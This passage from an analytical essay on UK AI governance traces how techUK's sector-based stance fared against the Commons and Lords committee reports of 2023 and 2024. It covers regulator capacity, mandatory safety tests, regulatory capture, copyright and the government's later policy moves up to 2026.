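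Milward said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and that Microsoft was not developing one. Perhaps without meaning to, he raised a more practical difficulty, since a law against a class of algorithms needs a definition that companies can recognise in their own work.

### How long to wait

Cohen wanted to prepare early because nobody knew when such AI would come. He saw a small chance of it within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60. Birtwistle also wanted urgency, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that rules are much harder to impose once a technology is in mass use, because businesses and the public have come to depend on it. Within a year, LLMs had gone from impressive demonstrations to a part of search engines and office software. Even if the government published a bill the next day, he said, it would probably take months or years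 to come into force.

Holden warned against the opposite mistake, "a knee-jerk response" that gave regulators new powers before anyone had established what they needed. A hasty law can fail to solve the problem it was written for, and Parliament may not find time to correct it for years. But waiting also has drawbacks, which grow as more products depend on the same few models.

Legislation is slow, and the government could start on a bill while a review was under way, which weakens the case for finishing the review first. Holden also gave her review no deadline, so it could become an excuse for delay. At least one change hardly needed a review. Ostmann said regulators found it very difficult to share information with one another, including the results of their investigations, and that Parliament could probably fix this relatively easily.

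## How the committees' reports and the government responded

Both committees accepted techUK's main argument, that existing regulators should deal with AI first, but they wanted the law to do more than techUK had asked for.

### The Commons interim report

The Commons committee heard 24 witnesses before publishing its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. The report quoted Holden twice, on her suggestion of an expanded DRCF and on her criticism of the EU's draft AI Act as centralised and inflexible. Other witnesses had made both points. RELX, an information company, also wanted more regulators to work through the DRCF, and Milward of Microsoft criticised the EU more harshly. The report lists techUK's written submission but never cites it, so there is little sign that techUK in particular changed the committee's mind.

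The MPs reached a conclusion similar to techUK's, and for one of the same reasons. They thought the sector-based approach was "a sensible starting point" because new regulators take time to set up. But they doubted it would be enough for all twelve challenges they had identified, which ranged from bias and privacy to legal liability and threats to human life. They thought these might need a stronger central function than the White Paper proposed.

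The MPs also asked the government for a gap analysis of the regulators' powers, money and staff. Holden had proposed a review before any new powers, but the MPs also wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session that began that November. With a general election coming, they thought a bill that missed this session was unlikely to become law until late 2025, nearly three years after the White Paper. By then the EU's Act might have become the standard that everyone followed.

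The bill could have been modest, because the only provision the MPs named was the due regard duty, which would bind regulators and not companies. techUK could easily have accepted that duty, which would have changed little if Birtwistle was right about how weak it was.

In the same report, the MPs rejected calls for a pause in AI development, which they thought nobody could enforce. They said it would be irresponsible to ignore AI leaders who called for regulation, but added that companies with an advantage sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers. This warning fits companies that ask for new rules, such as OpenAI, whose chief executive had told the US Senate in May that regulation was essential. It fits techUK less well, because techUK was mostly arguing against such rules.

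The King's Speech of 7 November 2023 included no AI bill. In its reply to the committee nine days later, the government kept to its non-statutory approach. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had already told MPs in July that the first steps probably did not need legislation.

### The Lords report and the regulators

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. This report too cites Holden twice, once for her view that the UK should keep to its own "proportionate, risk-based and outcomes-focused" path, and once, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, on the need to fund the central function well. The committee agreed on both points. It supported the White Paper's overall approach and advised against copying the EU, the US or China.

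The peers also decided against extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs, because the technology was too new and a law might stifle innovation. This gives techUK's case only limited support. A general AI law was outside the inquiry's scope, so the peers did not reject one.

The peers mainly criticised the pace of work on the central function, which they called inadequate. The White Paper had promised a plan for the function within six months, by the end of September 2023. In November, witnesses from Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office still did not know what shape it would take. The science and technology department told the committee that the function had 23 staff, ten evaluating risks and 13 working on analysis, coordination and delivery. That is a small team to support about 90 regulators. The peers asked the department to put more resources into the function, but did not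 take up Holden's request to make it independent of ministers.

The committee also wrote to ten regulators to ask how well prepared they were. Six of the replies give an idea of the range:

| Regulator | Specialist staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 data scientists, 3 people in an AI lab | None |
| Ofcom | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts | Recruiting |
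| Competition and Markets Authority | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 11 more specialists |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 on AI governance, many more on related issues | Under review |
| MHRA | 1.5 on AI governance, 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology roles |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | No AI governance specialists or data scientists | Wants data scientists but has little funding |

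The regulators described their staff in different ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Even so, the MHRA had fewer than four specialists in AI and data in early 2024, which is a problem for techUK because its case is strongest in medicine. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's position may be worse, because bias can arise in any sector and the commission said it could not afford to pursue legal remedies.

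The replies also bear on the argument between Holden and Birtwistle about whether most regulators lacked powers or only capacity. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that both were a problem. Regulators repeatedly said they lacked the expertise for technical audits and the powers to get information from developers and examine AI systems in use. Their penalties varied so much that similar failures could have different consequences in different sectors. The ten letters support Birtwistle, though they are only a start on the in-depth review Holden wanted.

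The peers recommended standardised powers for the main regulators to demand information about AI and audit it, backed by penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. This would keep the sector-based approach but probably require legislation, since regulators cannot give themselves new legal powers. The peers also wanted the central function to help write common guidance on problems that no single regulator was responsible for, such as inaccurate or inexplicable answers.

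### Upstream developers and mandatory tests

techUK's members disagreed about liability. Zoë Webster of BT told the inquiry she was concerned that BT would be held accountable for faults in a foundation model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on" or how the developer had tested it. She said this was limiting adoption. Microsoft argued that developers could not be expected to reduce the risks of many different uses they could barely see. Both complaints are reasonable, but accepting either would put more of the responsibility on the other company. Because techUK represents both, it will find it hard to say much about who should pay.

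The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that developers bear some responsibility, because misuse is foreseeable and customers know little about the underlying model. It recommended that the government ask the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, to examine how much responsibility they bear.

The peers were firmer about the most powerful models. They welcomed promises from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give the government early access to their models for safety research, but thought it naïve to rely on such promises in the long term. OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 had shown that the people who make a promise can suddenly lose their jobs. The government had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and no regulator had a clear power to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model after releasing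 it.

The peers proposed mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. The government would see the results and have powers to require safety changes, suspend a release, order a recall or make websites take a model down. Deciding which models to test would be difficult because capability matters most but is hardest to measure, while size, cost and computing power are easy to measure but predict danger imperfectly. The peers suggested combining these measures. The government's AI Safety Institute would develop the criteria with companies, regulators and civil society, and revise them as the technology changed.

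This is the report's largest departure from techUK's position. The tests would apply to a model based on its capabilities, before anyone has put it to a particular use, so they would cover much of what Birtwistle said sector regulators could not reach. They are also in slight tension with the peers' rejection of extensive legislation on LLMs, because powers to stop a release or order a recall would need a legal basis, though a short act might be enough. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected binding requirements at some point.

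The peers proposed the tests even though they did not share Cohen's fears. They thought that concerns about human extinction were exaggerated and that the government had concentrated too much on them. They judged an existential disaster almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten. That forecast is confident, given that the committee also found no agreed warning signs for much smaller catastrophes. But the case for testing does not depend on it, since the risk of a model helping someone to make a biological weapon would be enough to justify the tests.

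The Lords committee and techUK were closest on AI assurance. The committee made accredited standards and common auditing methods the immediate priority, and wanted public bodies to require them when buying AI. It also warned against letting audits become box-ticking.

### Regulatory capture

The peers called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and described two main ways it could happen. One is lobbying. The other can occur without bad intentions, when officials who lack technical knowledge depend on a few private experts and gradually come to see the problem as those experts do. Either can produce rules that suit established companies and keep new ones out.

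Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the inquiry that the danger was very serious. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against letting large AI companies form "a government-protected cartel" based on speculative risks. Venture capital firms make money when new companies succeed, so it also had an interest in the outcome. The committee noted that witnesses' interests partly shaped their arguments about the market.

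The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted officials to keep talking to industry, since stopping would have left them knowing even less. Like Holden, it supported secondments from companies, but it also wanted safeguards and secondments from universities and civil society. Its suggestions included more technical training for officials, outside criticism of draft policies, measures of how new standards affect competition, and public consultation on proposed technical standards. When the committee asked Camrose what his department was doing about the problem, he did not suggest any stronger governance measures.

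The warning clearly applies to organisations like techUK, which supply the government with expertise as well as opinions, although the report does not accuse techUK of anything. techUK's preference for light rules does not exempt it, because the lack of a rule can also favour the companies that the rule would have bound.

techUK responded on the day of publication with a short and neutral summary. In techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, readers could learn about the mandatory tests, the slow central function, the proposed powers for regulators and the review of liability. techUK did not say whether it agreed with any of them. It also left out regulatory capture. In the committee's executive summary, the recommendation to make competition an explicit policy objective comes under a heading about guarding against capture, and techUK kept the recommendation without the warning.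 A brief summary has to omit a lot, so this may mean nothing, but it is a noticeable omission from a trade association.

### Copyright

The peers criticised technology companies most sharply over copyright. Nobody had asked Holden about copyright because her panel dealt with the White Paper, which did not cover it.

Much of the text on which developers train LLMs is under copyright, and they often use it without permission or payment. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told the inquiry that developers were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" and that some had used a database of pirated books. OpenAI said it was impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material and that it believed the law did not forbid training. Microsoft, a techUK member, argued that analysing publicly available, lawfully accessed works should not need a licence, because copyright does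 not protect ideas.

The legal question depends partly on what gets copied. A finished model contains statistical patterns and not necessarily the books themselves, but collecting and processing the text may involve making at least a temporary copy. UK law allows some temporary copies, but Conway and Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University, thought the exception was too narrow to cover LLMs. Meta's representative expected the courts to take ten years or more to settle the question.

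The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said it was unfair for companies to make vast sums from other people's work without permission or compensation, though it did not decide who was right about the law. It said the government "cannot sit on its hands" until the courts had ruled, and should publish its own view of whether the law protected rightsholders enough. The Intellectual Property Office was then trying to get both sides to agree a voluntary code. If that failed by spring 2024, the committee wanted ministers to prepare a definitive solution, with legislation if necessary. It also wanted authors and publishers to have a way to check whether their work was in a training set, which most cannot do.

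techUK reduced all this to a line saying that fairness should be a priority and that the government must resolve copyright disputes "definitively". Both sides could agree with that.

### What the government did next

On 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report, the government published its response to the White Paper consultation. It kept the central function inside the department and announced the £10 million fund for regulators. Divided equally among 90 regulators, the fund would give each about £110,000, enough for perhaps one or two specialists for a year. The government accepted that AI would eventually need legislation but said it was too early, and admitted that the talks on a voluntary copyright code had failed. In its formal reply to the peers in May, it left the copyright question open and did not bring in mandatory tests.

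The Commons committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for the election. It said the £10 million was clearly insufficient and that the next government should agree further funding with the regulators. The report was more cautious about legislation than the interim one. The MPs now wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing laws, regulators and companies' voluntary commitments proved inadequate. They changed their position partly because the session in which they had wanted a bill was over, but the change also brought them closer to techUK's view.

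Labour won the election and promised something closer to the Lords proposal. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It kept to that plan in its January 2025 reply to the Commons committee, leaving most other uses of AI to existing regulators, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 touched on AI, but on copyright it only required ministers to publish reports and did not settle the dispute.

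Policy on assurance advanced further. In September 2025 the science and technology department published a roadmap for independent AI assurance, which proposed a consortium to work on a code of ethics for assessors, the skills they need and the information that companies should give them. In June 2026 techUK announced its role as head of the consortium's industry advisory group. This is a clear success for techUK, but it is also the kind of arrangement the peers had in mind when they recommended outside criticism and public consultation on standards. Assessors need to see a model's training data and test results to audit it properly, and techUK's members include companies that would have to provide them.
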